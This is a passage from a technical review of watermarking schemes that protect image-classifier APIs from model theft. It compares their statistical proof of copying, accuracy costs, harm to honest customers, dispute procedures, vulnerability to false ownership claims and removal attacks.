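The hard-label results support the case for flipping. Watermark accuracy never fell below 38%, whereas EWE's ranged from 0% to 35% in the same tests. For an owner, p-Bayes is the most worrying attack. With KnockOff queries, it gave the thief the most accurate copy on all four tasks, and on three of them it left the watermark weaker than almost any other attack did.

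To estimate how many triggers the owner must send to a suspect, the paper uses

*N* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *w*²

where *w* is the watermark accuracy and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the error rates the owner accepts. Halving the watermark accuracy quadruples the number of queries. For a 1 in 10,000 risk of accusing an innocent model and a 1% risk of missing a copy, *z*₁ is 3.89 and *z*₂ is 2.33. The lowest figure in the table, 20.4%, then requires 1,857 queries, against 193,252 for MEA-Defender's lowest, which was 2%. The paper's headline comparison of 200 queries with 12,000 implies looser error rates.

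These are rough planning figures. The formula is a standard one for comparing the averages of two groups, and its input should be the difference between them in standard deviations, but *Neural Honeytrace* uses the watermark accuracy itself. If unmarked models almost never give the target label, far fewer queries would be enough.

### The cost in accuracy

The CIFAR-10 classifier with this watermark was right on 91.4% of ordinary test images, slightly more than classifiers with the four rival schemes (90.1% to 90.9%). On birds it was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 82.0% to 82.7% for the rivals.

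The scheme marks copies but also makes them much less accurate. A plain KnockOff copy of the bird classifier reached only 42.6% accuracy, while copies of the rival schemes' classifiers reached 73% to 74%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47.0% and 65% to 67%.

But the API must alter a great many replies to spoil a copy this badly. The thief's pictures came from outside the owner's data. When the thief queried the CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-100 images instead, the copy's accuracy rose to 66.9% and its watermark accuracy fell from 52.4% to 26.8%. The API apparently changes its replies to unfamiliar pictures much more than its replies to familiar ones, which fits the rule that reduces the changes when the classifier is at least 95% confident. An honest customer's blurred or oddly lit photograph is unfamiliar too. The test accuracies above probably understate how much accuracy such customers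 lose, because they come from images much like the training data.

### A thief who knows the scheme

In the hardest test of Neural Honeytrace, the thief had pairs of the classifier's original and altered replies, and used them to train a network that undoes the changes. On CIFAR-10, this reduced watermark accuracy from 65.0% to 11.8%, but it also reduced the copy's test accuracy from 83.2% to 64.2%. The same attack left watermark accuracy at 4.4% for EWE and 10.8% for MEA-Defender, and those copies were still 86% accurate.

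A thief who has read the paper might try a simpler attack, because the published algorithm decides each flip by a fresh random draw, without the keyed hash that makes DAWN repeat its answers. If the API returns hard labels, the thief can send each picture five times and keep the majority label. At a similarity of 0.6, this would reduce the flips from about 216 per 1,000 pictures to 71. The smoothing attack in the tests is similar, but it averages probabilities over only three versions of each picture. An owner could base the draw on a keyed hash instead, but the thief might then get fresh draws by changing a pixel, as with DAWN.

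### Guided flips compared with random ones

Smoothing shows most clearly what an owner gains by letting similarity guide the changes. The table compares KnockOff copies made with and without it.

| Task | DAWN, plain copying | DAWN, smoothing | Neural Honeytrace, plain copying | Neural Honeytrace, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 6.5% | 65.0% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 52.4% | 76.4% |
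| Caltech-256 | 43.4% | 0.9% | 59.6% | 33.4% |
| CUB-200 | 45.5% | 0.2% | 52.8% | 34.2% |

DAWN usually computes a new hash for each altered version of a picture. The picture's features stay much the same, however, so Neural Honeytrace treats the versions alike, and the average still contains the watermark.

The plain-copying columns understate how well DAWN's watermark survives. In the tests, half of all queries were meant to represent honest customers, and everyone's marked answers were apparently pooled into one trigger set, so a copy could match only about half of it. If checked against only the triggers DAWN recorded for the thief's account, these copies would have matched roughly 90% or more. Against a thief who takes no countermeasures, random flips therefore survive at least as well as guided ones, and they can also identify the account. Neural Honeytrace uses the same triggers for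 everyone, so a match doesn't show who made the copy.

The two kinds of flip also affect different honest customers. DAWN gives every customer the same small share of wrong answers, whatever pictures they send. With guided flips, a customer whose pictures look unlike any trigger may never get a wrong answer from the watermark, while an animal shelter that photographs cats and dogs together would repeatedly get the label "fox". The owner can reduce this harm by choosing source classes that customers rarely photograph together.

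## How many matching answers prove copying, and what do they cost in accuracy?

A classifier that was not copied from the owner's will sometimes give the owner's unusual label by accident, so a few matches prove little. The owner can get stronger evidence by planting more marks, but each of DAWN's marks is a wrong answer to a customer, and schemes that train a watermark into the protected model make it less accurate. How much accuracy the owner loses depends largely on how certain the claim of copying must be.

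### DAWN's binomial test

Suppose a customer received three marked answers from a classifier with ten classes, and a model that wasn't copied matches each with probability 1/10. It matches all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. It can match exactly two in three ways, each with probability 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009, so the chance of at least two matches is 0.001 + 3 × 0.009 = 0.028.

For *n* marks and *m* classes, the chance of at least *k* matches is

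*P* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · (1/*m*)ʲ · (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* marks match. Szyller and colleagues write the same sum in terms of mismatches.

The paper's main example has ten classes and 109 marks, and at least half the marks must match, so *k* is 55. The first term of the sum is about 4.9 × 10³¹ × 10⁻⁵⁵ × 0.9⁵⁴, or 1.7 × 10⁻²⁶. Each later term is roughly a tenth of the previous one, and the total is 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶.

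The chance of a false match on each list must be so small partly because the owner may have to search many lists. An owner who compares a suspect model with the lists of a million customers has a million opportunities for a false match. Szyller and colleagues want the chance of any false match to stay below 2⁻⁶⁴, or 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰, so the chance for each list must stay below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. A list of 109 marks meets that limit. Ten times as many customers would require only four or five more marks per list.

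Searching the lists also takes time. For a 256-class model, Szyller and colleagues estimate that checking 100,000 lists takes seven hours on one graphics processor, or an hour and a quarter if the judge first tries only five images from each. They assume the judge can query the suspect model for free. Searching a million lists of 27 images each in full would take 27 million queries, which a commercial service would normally charge for and probably notice.

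The owner also has to choose what share of the marks must match. If a claim required 90%, 32 marks would be enough with ten classes. But one copy in DAWN's tests matched only 71% of its marks, so a 90% threshold would miss it.

A lower threshold catches more copies but also makes an innocent model more likely to be flagged by chance. Some copies trained with dropout or weight decay reproduced only 20% to 35% of 250 marks, and Szyller and colleagues suggest accepting a 20% match in such cases, which they still consider reliable. With ten classes, 20% is too low a threshold for a large API. An innocent model would match at least 50 of 250 marks with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, so one or two lists in a million would reach the threshold by chance. A 20% match would still be good evidence against a single customer the owner already suspected for other reasons.

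### How many answers the API must alter

The marking rate is the number of marks needed divided by the number of queries a thief needs. The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the values in its results table are correct. For the digit classifier, 109 marks in 25,600 queries means altering 0.43% of answers. The last column below shows the rate if 5,000 queries were enough, as Lukas and colleagues found for a CIFAR-10 thief who started from a pretrained network. They didn't test the other tasks this way, so those figures are only illustrations.

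| Protected model | Classes | Thief's queries | Marks needed | Answers altered | Answers altered if 5,000 queries suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 25,600 | 109 | 0.43% | 2.2% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 43 | 25,520 | 47 | 0.18% | 0.94% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 10 | 100,000 | 109 | 0.11% | 2.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 100,000 | 27 | 0.03% | 0.54% |

A marked answer lowers accuracy only if the original answer was right, so the loss is the marking rate times the model's accuracy. The digit classifier drops from 99.1% to 98.7%. The large CIFAR-10 classifier drops from 94.7% to 94.6% at the published rate, but would drop to about 92.6% at 2.2%. An owner who underestimates the thief and sets the rate too low keeps more accuracy but gets too little evidence. At 0.11%, such a thief receives only about five marks. An innocent model would match all of them once in 100,000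 tries, which is far too often for a search of a million lists.

The published rates are also slightly too low, because the hash makes the number of marks vary. A rate of 0.43% gives the digit thief 109 marks on average, so nearly half of these thieves would receive fewer. An owner who wanted a 95% chance of at least 109 marks would need a rate of about 0.5%.

Accuracy falls much further if thieves split their queries among several accounts and the owner wants enough marks to prove copying by each account separately. Szyller and colleagues calculate that the Caltech-256 classifier could be protected against 35 such accounts with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. The same protection for the large CIFAR-10 classifier would require altering 3.8% of its answers, because it has fewer classes and needs four times as many marks per account.

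An owner could reduce all these rates by accepting less certainty. If the owner accepted a one-in-a-billion risk across a million customers, 63 marks would be enough for ten classes, and the digit API would alter 0.25% of its answers.

### Does an innocent model really match one time in *m*?

Szyller and colleagues assume a match probability of 1/*m* "for simplicity", which can be too high or too low. A marked answer always differs from the protected model's own answer, so an innocent model can match it only on images where the two models disagree. Two good digit classifiers might agree on 98% of ordinary digits, which would limit chance matches to 2%.

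The risk is greater with the unrelated photographs that KnockOff sends. A photograph of a teapot has no correct answer in a bird classifier, so an innocent model may often disagree with the API's model about it. DAWN's shuffle makes a match more likely because it moves the highest probability to another class near the top of the list. If it shuffles three classes, half of the marked answers name the runner-up, which another model would also be likely to choose. If the two models disagreed on 60% of such pictures and the innocent one picked the marked class in a third of those cases, it would match 20% of the marks.

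Here is how the match rate affects the test with ten classes, 109 marks and a 50% threshold:

| Innocent model's match rate | Chance of passing on one list | Expected false matches in a million lists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 × 10⁻⁴² | 9 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 10% | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 20% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 30% | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |

At 20%, the evidence is still strong, but much weaker than the advertised 2⁻⁶⁴. At 30%, a search of a million lists would wrongly identify several customers as the source of a model that was not copied.

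Szyller and colleagues didn't measure how often independent models match DAWN's marks. The nearest evidence comes from a test in which a thief trained a second copy on the first copy's answers to different images. On Caltech-256, the second copy matched 9.7% of the marks, compared with 0.4% for a rate of 1/*m*. The second copy wasn't independent and may have inherited something from the first, and the 9.7% apparently reflects only three matches in 31. But if an independent model matched 10% of the time, 27 marks would leave about a 1 in 18 chance of a false match somewhere in a million lists.

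The formula also treats the matches as independent. A model trained without the API's answers could still match many similar marks if it often mistakes one class for another, so large accidental totals would be more common than the formula predicts. An owner can check for both problems by training several such models and counting their matches. That would give a realistic match rate, but no experiment can directly confirm a probability as small as 10⁻²⁶.

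### EWE's t-test

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* sets a much lower standard of proof. It uses a t-test at the 95% confidence level to check whether the suspect's watermark accuracy differs from an unmarked model's by more than sampling error would explain.

Suppose the suspect model gives the target label to 19 of 100 triggers, and an unmarked model would do so for 10. The standard error is √(0.19 × 0.81 / 100), or 3.9 percentage points, so the difference of 9 points is 2.3 standard errors. This exceeds the cut-off for 95% confidence, which is about 1.7, so the claim of copying succeeds.

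Jia and colleagues use at least 30 queries because the test's approximation is unreliable with fewer. They find that 30 are enough if watermark accuracy is above 23%. The lowest watermark accuracy they saw in a copied model was 18.7%, on CIFAR-10, and at that level the owner needs just under 100 queries.

At 95% confidence, the test wrongly flags up to one innocent model in 20. An owner who tested 200 independent services could expect about ten false alarms. A positive result would therefore justify further investigation but would hardly justify a public accusation. DAWN's target, by comparison, is one false match in 18 quintillion searches.

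Most of that gap comes from the confidence levels the researchers chose. At 95% confidence, DAWN would need only three marks against a single customer, as in the example at the start. An EWE owner could reach 2⁻⁶⁴ by the binomial formula with roughly 1,100 triggers, if copies matched on 19% of them and unmarked models on 10%. Extra test queries don't reduce accuracy for EWE's customers, whereas each extra DAWN mark gives a customer another wrong answer. But EWE's triggers all come from one source class and have one target label, so their matches are less likely to be independent.

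Both calculations assume a 10% match rate for unmarked models. Jia and colleagues call this a conservative upper bound and report often seeing much lower rates. Kim and colleagues' measurement of 2% on an unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier is consistent with that, but Xiao and colleagues measured 17.5%. The 100-trigger test above requires only 17 matches for a claim, so it would flag an unmarked model like theirs more often than not. An owner therefore has to measure the rate for each trigger set rather than infer it from the number of classes.

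The published probabilities also depend heavily on the choice of test. Kim and colleagues report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ for copies of their margin-based classifier made from hard labels, which matched 51 of 100 triggers. DAWN's formula, with a match rate of 1/10, would give about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ for the same number of matches. A paper that reports a smaller probability therefore doesn't necessarily have a stronger watermark.

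### Accuracy and survival under one set-up

In a comparison published in November 2025, Xiao and colleagues watermarked an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 with each of four methods: EWE, MEA-Defender, margin-based watermarking and Blend, an ordinary backdoor whose trigger is a faint pattern laid over the whole picture. The thief sent 25,000 queries from a pool of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, using two attacks that try to pick the most informative ones. The ranges in the last column cover both attacks.

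| Scheme | Test accuracy of protected model | Watermark accuracy of unmarked model | Watermark accuracy of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 93.6% | – | – |
| Blend | 93.6% | 1.5% | 39–43% |
| EWE | 92.0% | 17.5% | 99% or more |
| MEA-Defender | 85.9% | 1.0% | 99% |
| Margin-based | 73.8% | 10% | 10% |

On these figures EWE is the best choice, since its watermark survives almost completely in copies and lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. MEA-Defender's watermark survives equally well but lowers accuracy by 7.6 points. Margin-based watermarking lowers it by 19.8 points, and copies don't keep the watermark. Blend doesn't lower accuracy, and its 40% match rate is overwhelming evidence of copying when unmarked models match 1.5% of the time. But Blend isn't dependable, because Xiao and colleagues found that its watermark never reached the copies on ImageNette, a set of larger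 photographs in ten classes.

The comparison did not include DAWN. With 25,000 queries and 109 marks, DAWN would alter 0.44% of answers and lower this classifier's accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, a quarter of EWE's loss. DAWN would reduce accuracy more than EWE if the thief needed fewer than about 6,500 queries.

#### Why EWE did so much better than before

EWE's results on CIFAR-10 vary more between laboratories than those of any other scheme here:

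| Test | Watermark accuracy of protected model | Watermark accuracy of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 26% | 19% |
| Kim and colleagues, probability answers | 27% | 51% |
| Kim and colleagues, hard labels | 27% | 36% |
| Kim and colleagues, probability answers and true labels | 27% | 2% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 99.9% | 99% or more |

The middle column explains much of the difference. In the original paper, the protected model returned the target label for only about a quarter of the triggers, after a correction for chance. The copies kept nearly three quarters of that rate, so the watermark was weak mainly because training had barely embedded it in the protected model. Kim and colleagues ran the published code and had the same problem. Xiao and colleagues optimised the settings, made triggers amounting to 5% of the training data, and embedded the watermark almost perfectly.

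The results also depend on how the thief makes the copy. Mei and colleagues got 0.6% from copies made with hard labels, and Kim and colleagues got 2% when the thief also had the true labels. Lv and colleagues report 3.4% when the copy's network design differed from the protected model's. Xiao and colleagues used the same design for both, so their 99% is probably close to the best an owner can hope for. Their figure fell to about 60% on ImageNette.

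#### Why MEA-Defender and margin-based watermarking lost accuracy

In Lv and colleagues' main results, copies are nearly as accurate as the marked classifier, which reached 81.8% on CIFAR-10. Those results don't include an unmarked classifier, so a reader can't tell how much the watermark reduced accuracy. Lv and colleagues' marked 18-layer residual network reached 83.6%, ten points below Xiao and colleagues' unmarked one.

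Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the complexity of the training loss, whose terms conflict. The triggers in their test also made up 10% of the training data. On ImageNette, accuracy fell even more, from 88.1% to 74.4%, although copies still matched 68% to 73% of the triggers.

The result for margin-based watermarking is the least reliable. Xiao and colleagues used only ten triggers, so their 10% match rate is one match, the same as for an unmarked model. Kim and colleagues used 100 triggers in the experiments where copies matched on 51% to 82% of them. Kim's thief also queried the API with the owner's training images, while Xiao's thief had few CIFAR-10 images and used ImageNet images for the remaining queries.

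The protected model was also 14 points less accurate than Kim and colleagues' (87.8%), for a different reason. Xiao and colleagues say that the scheme is incompatible with data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly shifting and flipping training images to make them more varied. Training without it makes any CIFAR-10 classifier considerably less accurate. When they later trained the marked model further with augmentation, its accuracy rose to 82.5%. So at least nine of the twenty lost points seem to come from how the model was trained, and the wide margins may account for only part of the rest.

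### Who gets the wrong answers

Although the average loss in accuracy is only 0.4 points, a clinic that sent 10,000 retinal scans a year would receive about 43 deliberately wrong results at DAWN's rate of 0.43%. These would be hard to spot because DAWN makes them look plausible and returns the same wrong result if the clinic sends the scan again.

A test with only two outcomes, such as diseased or healthy, is even worse because every marked answer gives the opposite diagnosis. The owner also needs more marks, because the formula uses a 50% match rate for an innocent model. If a claim required 80% of the marks to match, the owner would need about 290 marks to reach DAWN's usual level of proof. That is 1.1% of the answers given to a thief who sends 25,600 queries.

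EWE's 1.6-point loss of accuracy would mean about 160 extra errors in the same 10,000 scans, compared with DAWN's 43. But the clinic could measure that loss before buying, and the provider wouldn't know which answers were wrong. With DAWN, the provider has the correct answer and sends a different one, which would be hard to justify to a patient whatever the average accuracy. The provider could leave hospitals' answers unmarked, but then a thief who obtained a hospital's account could make an unmarked copy.

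Szyller and colleagues mention medical imaging as a field where a watermark would be difficult to remove. Private scans are hard to collect, so a thief would struggle to find enough new images to train the watermark out of a copy. DAWN's marks may therefore last longest in the field where wrong answers do the most harm.

### Conflicts with privacy and robustness training

Szyller and Asokan have described conflicts between watermarks and two other protections that owners may want, training for privacy and training for robustness.

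Differentially private training limits how much any single training example can influence the model, usually by capping each example's effect and adding noise. This conflicts with trigger sets, which require the model to learn false labels from a few unusual examples. The conflict should be worst for schemes with about a hundred unrelated triggers, such as margin-based watermarking. EWE's triggers share a patch and can number in the thousands, so the network could still learn the pattern even if each example has little influence. With DAWN, the owner can still train the protected model with differential privacy. But a thief could train the copy the same way, which would make it harder for the copy to memorise individual marks, though it would probably also reduce the copy's accuracy.

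Robustness training teaches a model to keep its answer when someone changes an image slightly. EWE needs a small patch to change the answer for at least one class, so an owner who also wanted the model to resist patches would be training it towards two incompatible goals.

*Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) reports that planting watermarks through mislabelled training data harms the protected model beyond the triggers, by creating shortcuts even when the labels are random. Attackers who search for small changes to an image that fool the classifier can exploit these shortcuts, and they succeed significantly more often than against unmarked models. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness because the test images contain no such changes. With DAWN, any such weakness should end up in the thief's copy, since the protected model never trains on the marks.

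### Use by commercial providers

It is unclear whether any company watermarks the answers of a classifier it sells. The experiments above all used public research datasets and simulated attackers, and DAWN's million customers were hypothetical, used only in a calculation. Xiao and colleagues name Google, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose prediction services face extraction, but do not say these companies use watermarks.

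A provider would have reasons to keep its watermark secret: customers might object to paying for answers that are sometimes deliberately false, and thieves would know to look for the watermark. But DAWN would be difficult to use in complete secrecy, because the owner has to publish a sealed record of each customer's marks before making a claim. EWE and the other schemes that change only the protected model's training give customers no comparable sign of a watermark.

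## Can a watermark accuse an innocent model?

A watermark test can give a wrong verdict in three ways. An honest owner may test an independent model that matches enough marks by chance, a risk calculated in the previous section. *DeepTracer* (2025), a classifier watermark, handles this risk by measuring many marked and unmarked models and setting its threshold at 20% watermark accuracy. In ownership piracy, a thief adds a second watermark to a copy and claims to own it. In a false claim, a dishonest owner fabricates evidence against a competitor who copied nothing.

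More marks and higher thresholds make chance matches less likely but do little against fraud. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) forged a trigger set for a network that already carried a real one, and the network returned every expected label for both sets. *MeMark* (2026), a watermark for networks whose units communicate in pulses, tested a claimant who picked a secret key after inspecting an unaltered model, and the key matched all 32 bits. To rule out such forgeries, a judge has to know when each party chose its evidence.

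### DAWN's registration and dispute procedure

DAWN establishes the dates with hashes. A published hash doesn't reveal the data behind it, but anyone who later receives the data can check that it gives the same hash. Szyller and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. The owner publishes a hash of the protected model on a public record that stamps every entry with the time, such as a blockchain. Nobody can later backdate a different model.
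2. The owner publishes a hash of each customer's list of marks, linked to the model's hash, and adds updated versions as the list grows. The owner then can't change a registered label to fit a suspect's answers.
3. In a dispute, the owner sends the model and one customer's list to a judge in confidence. The judge recomputes both hashes and checks that the model's entry is older than the list's. This stops the owner from substituting another model or list, and the suspect never sees the marks in advance.
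4. The judge sends the marked images to the suspect's API and counts the matches, so the owner can't misreport the result.
5. The judge runs the same images through the protected model, which must disagree with every marked label. This excludes images that the owner's model simply gets wrong, since other models may make the same mistakes.
6. The suspect can contest the verdict by giving the judge the original of the suspect model. The judge checks that it answers the marked images as the API did, and looks up its hash. If that entry is older than the protected model's, the suspect wins.

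The judge also counts how many lists the owner has registered, to allow for accidental matches. Szyller and colleagues suggest the judge could be a program in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that other software can't read or alter.

Ruling for whoever registered their model first defeats ownership piracy. Suppose the owner registers the protected model in January, and a thief adds a watermark to a copy and registers it in June. The copy may contain both watermarks, but the owner wins because they registered first. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a test that doesn't depend on dates. Only the true owner can produce a version of the model without the other party's watermark.

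The rule protects only developers who register, because an innocent developer who never published a hash can't contest a verdict. Retraining a model changes its hash, so developers would have to register every update.

DAWN's written rules compare the dates of the two models, but they don't require the owner to have registered the marks before the suspect model appeared. An owner could also wait for a competitor's launch, find images on which the two models disagree, and register the competitor's answers as marks. Those marks would pass steps 3 to 5. Szyller and colleagues mention this trick as a reason for having a careful procedure, but preventing it would also require the judge to reject marks registered after the launch.

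### Evidence prepared before the suspect model exists

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that even strict dates don't prevent false claims. Two of its five authors, Szyller and Asokan, also worked on DAWN. The accuser in the paper acts before the suspect model is trained and knows nothing about it, but has data similar to what its developer will use.

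The attack uses adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that make a classifier err. An image that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task, a property called transferability. The accuser proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model to register as the protected model, and several independent helper models.
2. Take ordinary images and choose a wrong label *y*′ for each.
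3. Alter each image in 100 small steps that make all the models more likely to give the wrong label. No pixel may change by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255.
4. Register the altered images and their labels as a trigger set, and wait for a competitor.

In step 3, the accuser minimises

*L*(*F*(*x*), *y*′) + average over helper models of *L*(*F*ᵢ(*x*), *y*′)

where *F* is the accuser's model, *F*ᵢ is a helper model and *L* is the cross-entropy. An image that fools ten different models will probably fool an eleventh that the accuser has never seen.

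Some schemes make false accusations easier than others. Adi and colleagues' scheme accepts any wrong label, so the accuser can use whichever one the models tend to give. EWE requires the same target label for every trigger, and DAWN's hash determines the label for each image. The accuser must then craft images that the models misclassify as a particular class, and such images usually transfer less well to other models.

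Liu and colleagues argue that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples. In most schemes, a judge counts a trigger as evidence if its label is wrong and both the accuser's model and the suspect give that label. A transferable adversarial example has these same properties. Researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013 and still can't reliably prevent them. But the argument holds only if the accuser chooses the trigger images. A judge who chose them could avoid the problem without making any classifier more robust.

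### How often false claims succeeded

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and tested six. Four were watermarks: Adi and colleagues' trigger set, EWE, DAWN and Blind-Watermark, which disguises its triggers as ordinary images. The other two were fingerprints, which identify a model by its natural behaviour on selected inputs, so the owner doesn't have to change it. One fingerprint uses "conferrable" adversarial examples, which should fool copies but not independent models. The other, dataset inference, checks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data.

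The table lists the share of 100 false triggers on which an innocent model gave the claimed label. The innocent model's network design and training images were different from the accuser's. The strict threshold is the lowest match rate among real copies with honest triggers. The moderate threshold is halfway between the strict one and the highest match rate among independent models. Dataset inference is not in the table because it uses a different measure.

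| Scheme | CIFAR-10, innocent model | CIFAR-10, moderate / strict threshold | Ten ImageNet classes, innocent model | ImageNet, moderate / strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3% | 29.0% / 48.0% | 72.6% | 23.5% / 32.0% |
| EWE | 69.3% | 32.9% / 64.0% | 87.6% | 37.5% / 63.0% |
| Blind-Watermark | 94.3% | 61.5% / 100% | 72.6% | 65.0% / 100% |
| DAWN | 69.3% | 38.5% / 76.0% | 87.6% | 42.5% / 82.0% |
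| Conferrable examples | 94.3% | 57.5% / 87.0% | 72.6% | 30.0% / 46.0% |

Several figures repeat because schemes with the same labelling rule have the same results. Every false claim passed the moderate threshold, which Liu and colleagues consider the most realistic. They write that only Blind-Watermark withstood the attack at the strict threshold, but their own figures show that DAWN also did on CIFAR-10, where the false claim scored 69.3%, below the threshold of 76.0%.

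This gives little reassurance about DAWN, whose experiments accepted a claim at a 50% match rate. With ten classes, its formula puts the probability of getting 69 matches in 100 by chance at about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵. That probability doesn't apply here, because the formula assumes accidental matches and these were produced deliberately.

The attack also takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, making the images took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training each of the ten helper models took 18 minutes. The accuser's own model can be mediocre. One with 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the moderate thresholds against a suspect with 86.3% accuracy.

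### The test on Amazon Rekognition

Liu and colleagues also tried their false triggers on Amazon's Rekognition API, a commercial service that, among other things, labels faces in photographs as female or male. They didn't know its design or training data. They trained their own model and two helpers on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and altered 100 faces.

Rekognition gave the claimed wrong label for 68.0% of the false triggers made for EWE and DAWN, and for 68.4% of those made for the other trigger-set schemes. In the five examples shown in the paper, it classified the original face as female with at least 99.8% confidence and the altered one as male with between 88.3% and 99.9% confidence.

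A 68% match rate is high for this two-label task, where independent models matched at most 7% of honest DAWN marks and the strict threshold was 45%. DAWN's formula is more cautious because it assumes a 50% match rate for two classes. It puts the chance of 68 matches in 100 at about 1 in 5,000, but a search of a million customers' lists requires stronger evidence. An accuser could meet that standard by registering about 900 images with the same match rate.

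The EWE result means less because the genuine watermark barely transferred to the copies on this task. The strict threshold was 2%, so a judge could not have used the scheme for this task.

### Does DAWN's use of customer queries block the attack?

DAWN looks harder to abuse than schemes whose owners invent the triggers, because its marks must be images that a customer sent. Szyller (2024), in a talk also titled *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, explained that an accuser would select images pseudo-randomly, as an honest owner's filter would, and compute the wrong label for each. The accuser would then alter each image until the models gave that label.

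The alterations could change the hash, and with it the label. But DAWN's mapping function, which hides marks from thieves, also helps a dishonest owner because it ignores most small changes. More than 88% of the altered images kept their original description, and the owner can discard the rest.

Step 5 of the procedure should expose the fraud, because the altered images also fool the accuser's own model. Liu and colleagues present this check as a possible addition, although DAWN already includes it. They point out that the accuser can train the model to classify the altered images correctly before registering it.

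The judge can't verify the remaining rule, that a customer must have sent the images. The public record holds only hashes that the owner supplied, so the owner can attribute the altered images to any customer. Liu and colleagues suggest that customers sign their queries. Signing each one would add a lot of overhead, so a customer would periodically sign one hash that covers a batch.

Signatures would stop an owner from altering an honest customer's images. They fail if the customer works with the accuser, or if the accuser opened the account. Liu and colleagues propose punishing customers who sign altered images, but concede that this may not always be realistic. Punishment would also probably do little to deter someone using a sham account.

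A careful judge would therefore have to check more than DAWN's procedure requires:

- The customer signed the images, and the owner registered the secret key and the marks before the suspect model appeared.
- The keyed hash really selects each image for marking and gives the registered label.
- Unrelated models don't give the same labels.

Only the last check detects altered images that a colluding customer has signed. The judge could also ask what connects the account to the suspect. An innocent developer would have no connection to it, but a thief who used a false name might also appear to have none.

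### Remedies and their costs

Most of the remedies that Liu and colleagues discuss apply to only some schemes:

| Remedy | Watermarks | Fingerprints | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge trains independent models and rejects triggers that flag them all | yes | yes | the judge needs suitable data and computing power |
| The judge chooses the triggers | yes, except DAWN | yes, except dataset inference | for watermarks, the judge must act for every model, even without a dispute |
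| The accuser proves cryptographically that the triggers follow the scheme | no | yes, except dataset inference | the proof must cover the model's training, which is extremely expensive |
| Developers train their models to resist adversarial examples | yes | yes | lower accuracy and longer training |
| Customers sign their queries | DAWN only | no | collusion defeats it |

The most useful remedy for API watermarks is for the judge to train independent models. This works for DAWN and would also reveal whether chance matches are unexpectedly common. An accuser might use repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models behave and then design triggers that avoid them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting disputes or charging for them.

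This remedy also depends on dates. An accuser who can query the suspect model before registering any evidence can make images that fool only that model. The judge's models would then respond differently, which would seem to support the accusation. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamped registration, so models already in use are exposed to this simpler attack.

Training against adversarial examples can lower an innocent model's match rate, but the burden falls on the innocent party. On CIFAR-10, it cut the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered test accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. The reduced match rate is still above the moderate threshold of 29.0% for Adi and colleagues' scheme.

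### FIT-Print and targeted fingerprints

Many fingerprinting methods compare two models' outputs on inputs the owner chooses. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accuser can cheat by choosing very easy images, on which all good classifiers give similar, confident answers. It tries to make such false claims harder by fixing in advance what a copy must reproduce.

With FIT-Print, the owner instead registers a 256-bit message, such as a tiny black-and-white logo, and slightly alters 256 images until the model's answers encode it. In one version, each bit is 1 if the model's probabilities for an original image and its altered form have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, and −1 otherwise. A suspect model counts as a copy if at most 31.6% of the bits are wrong, which random bits would achieve about once in a billion attempts.

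In tests, FIT-Print recognised all 48 reused models and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. Five older black-box fingerprints raised false alarms in 4.0% to 39.6% of those comparisons. Shao and colleagues also simulated an accuser who used independent models to make the images more transferable, but none of the false claims succeeded. The protected model loses no accuracy, and preparing the images took less than 0.6 hours even for a large network.

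The comparisons were easier than a dispute between competitors would be, because the protected models classified either flowers or dog breeds, and two thirds of the "independent" models derived from classifiers for the other subject. The once-in-a-billion figure covers random images, not ones that an accuser has optimised. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance, and they rely on a trusted registry that doesn't yet exist.

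FIT-Print is a fingerprint, and its main idea doesn't transfer easily to watermarks. EWE and DAWN already dictate the label for each trigger, yet Liu and colleagues' false claims worked against both. *SWAP* (2025) is a watermark whose designers considered false claims registered in advance, but it protects soft prompts, learned inputs that adapt an image-and-text model to a task. In *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan (2025) still listed robustness against false accusations as needing improvement in model ownership schemes generally.

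## Which watermarks have been removed from stolen copies?

A thief can alter a stolen copy in any way before releasing it, and the owner can test only the altered version. Researchers have removed the watermarks of DAWN, EWE and MEA-Defender from copies with little loss of accuracy. But each attack needs suitable images, and researchers disagree about whether a real thief would have them.

### Copying the copy

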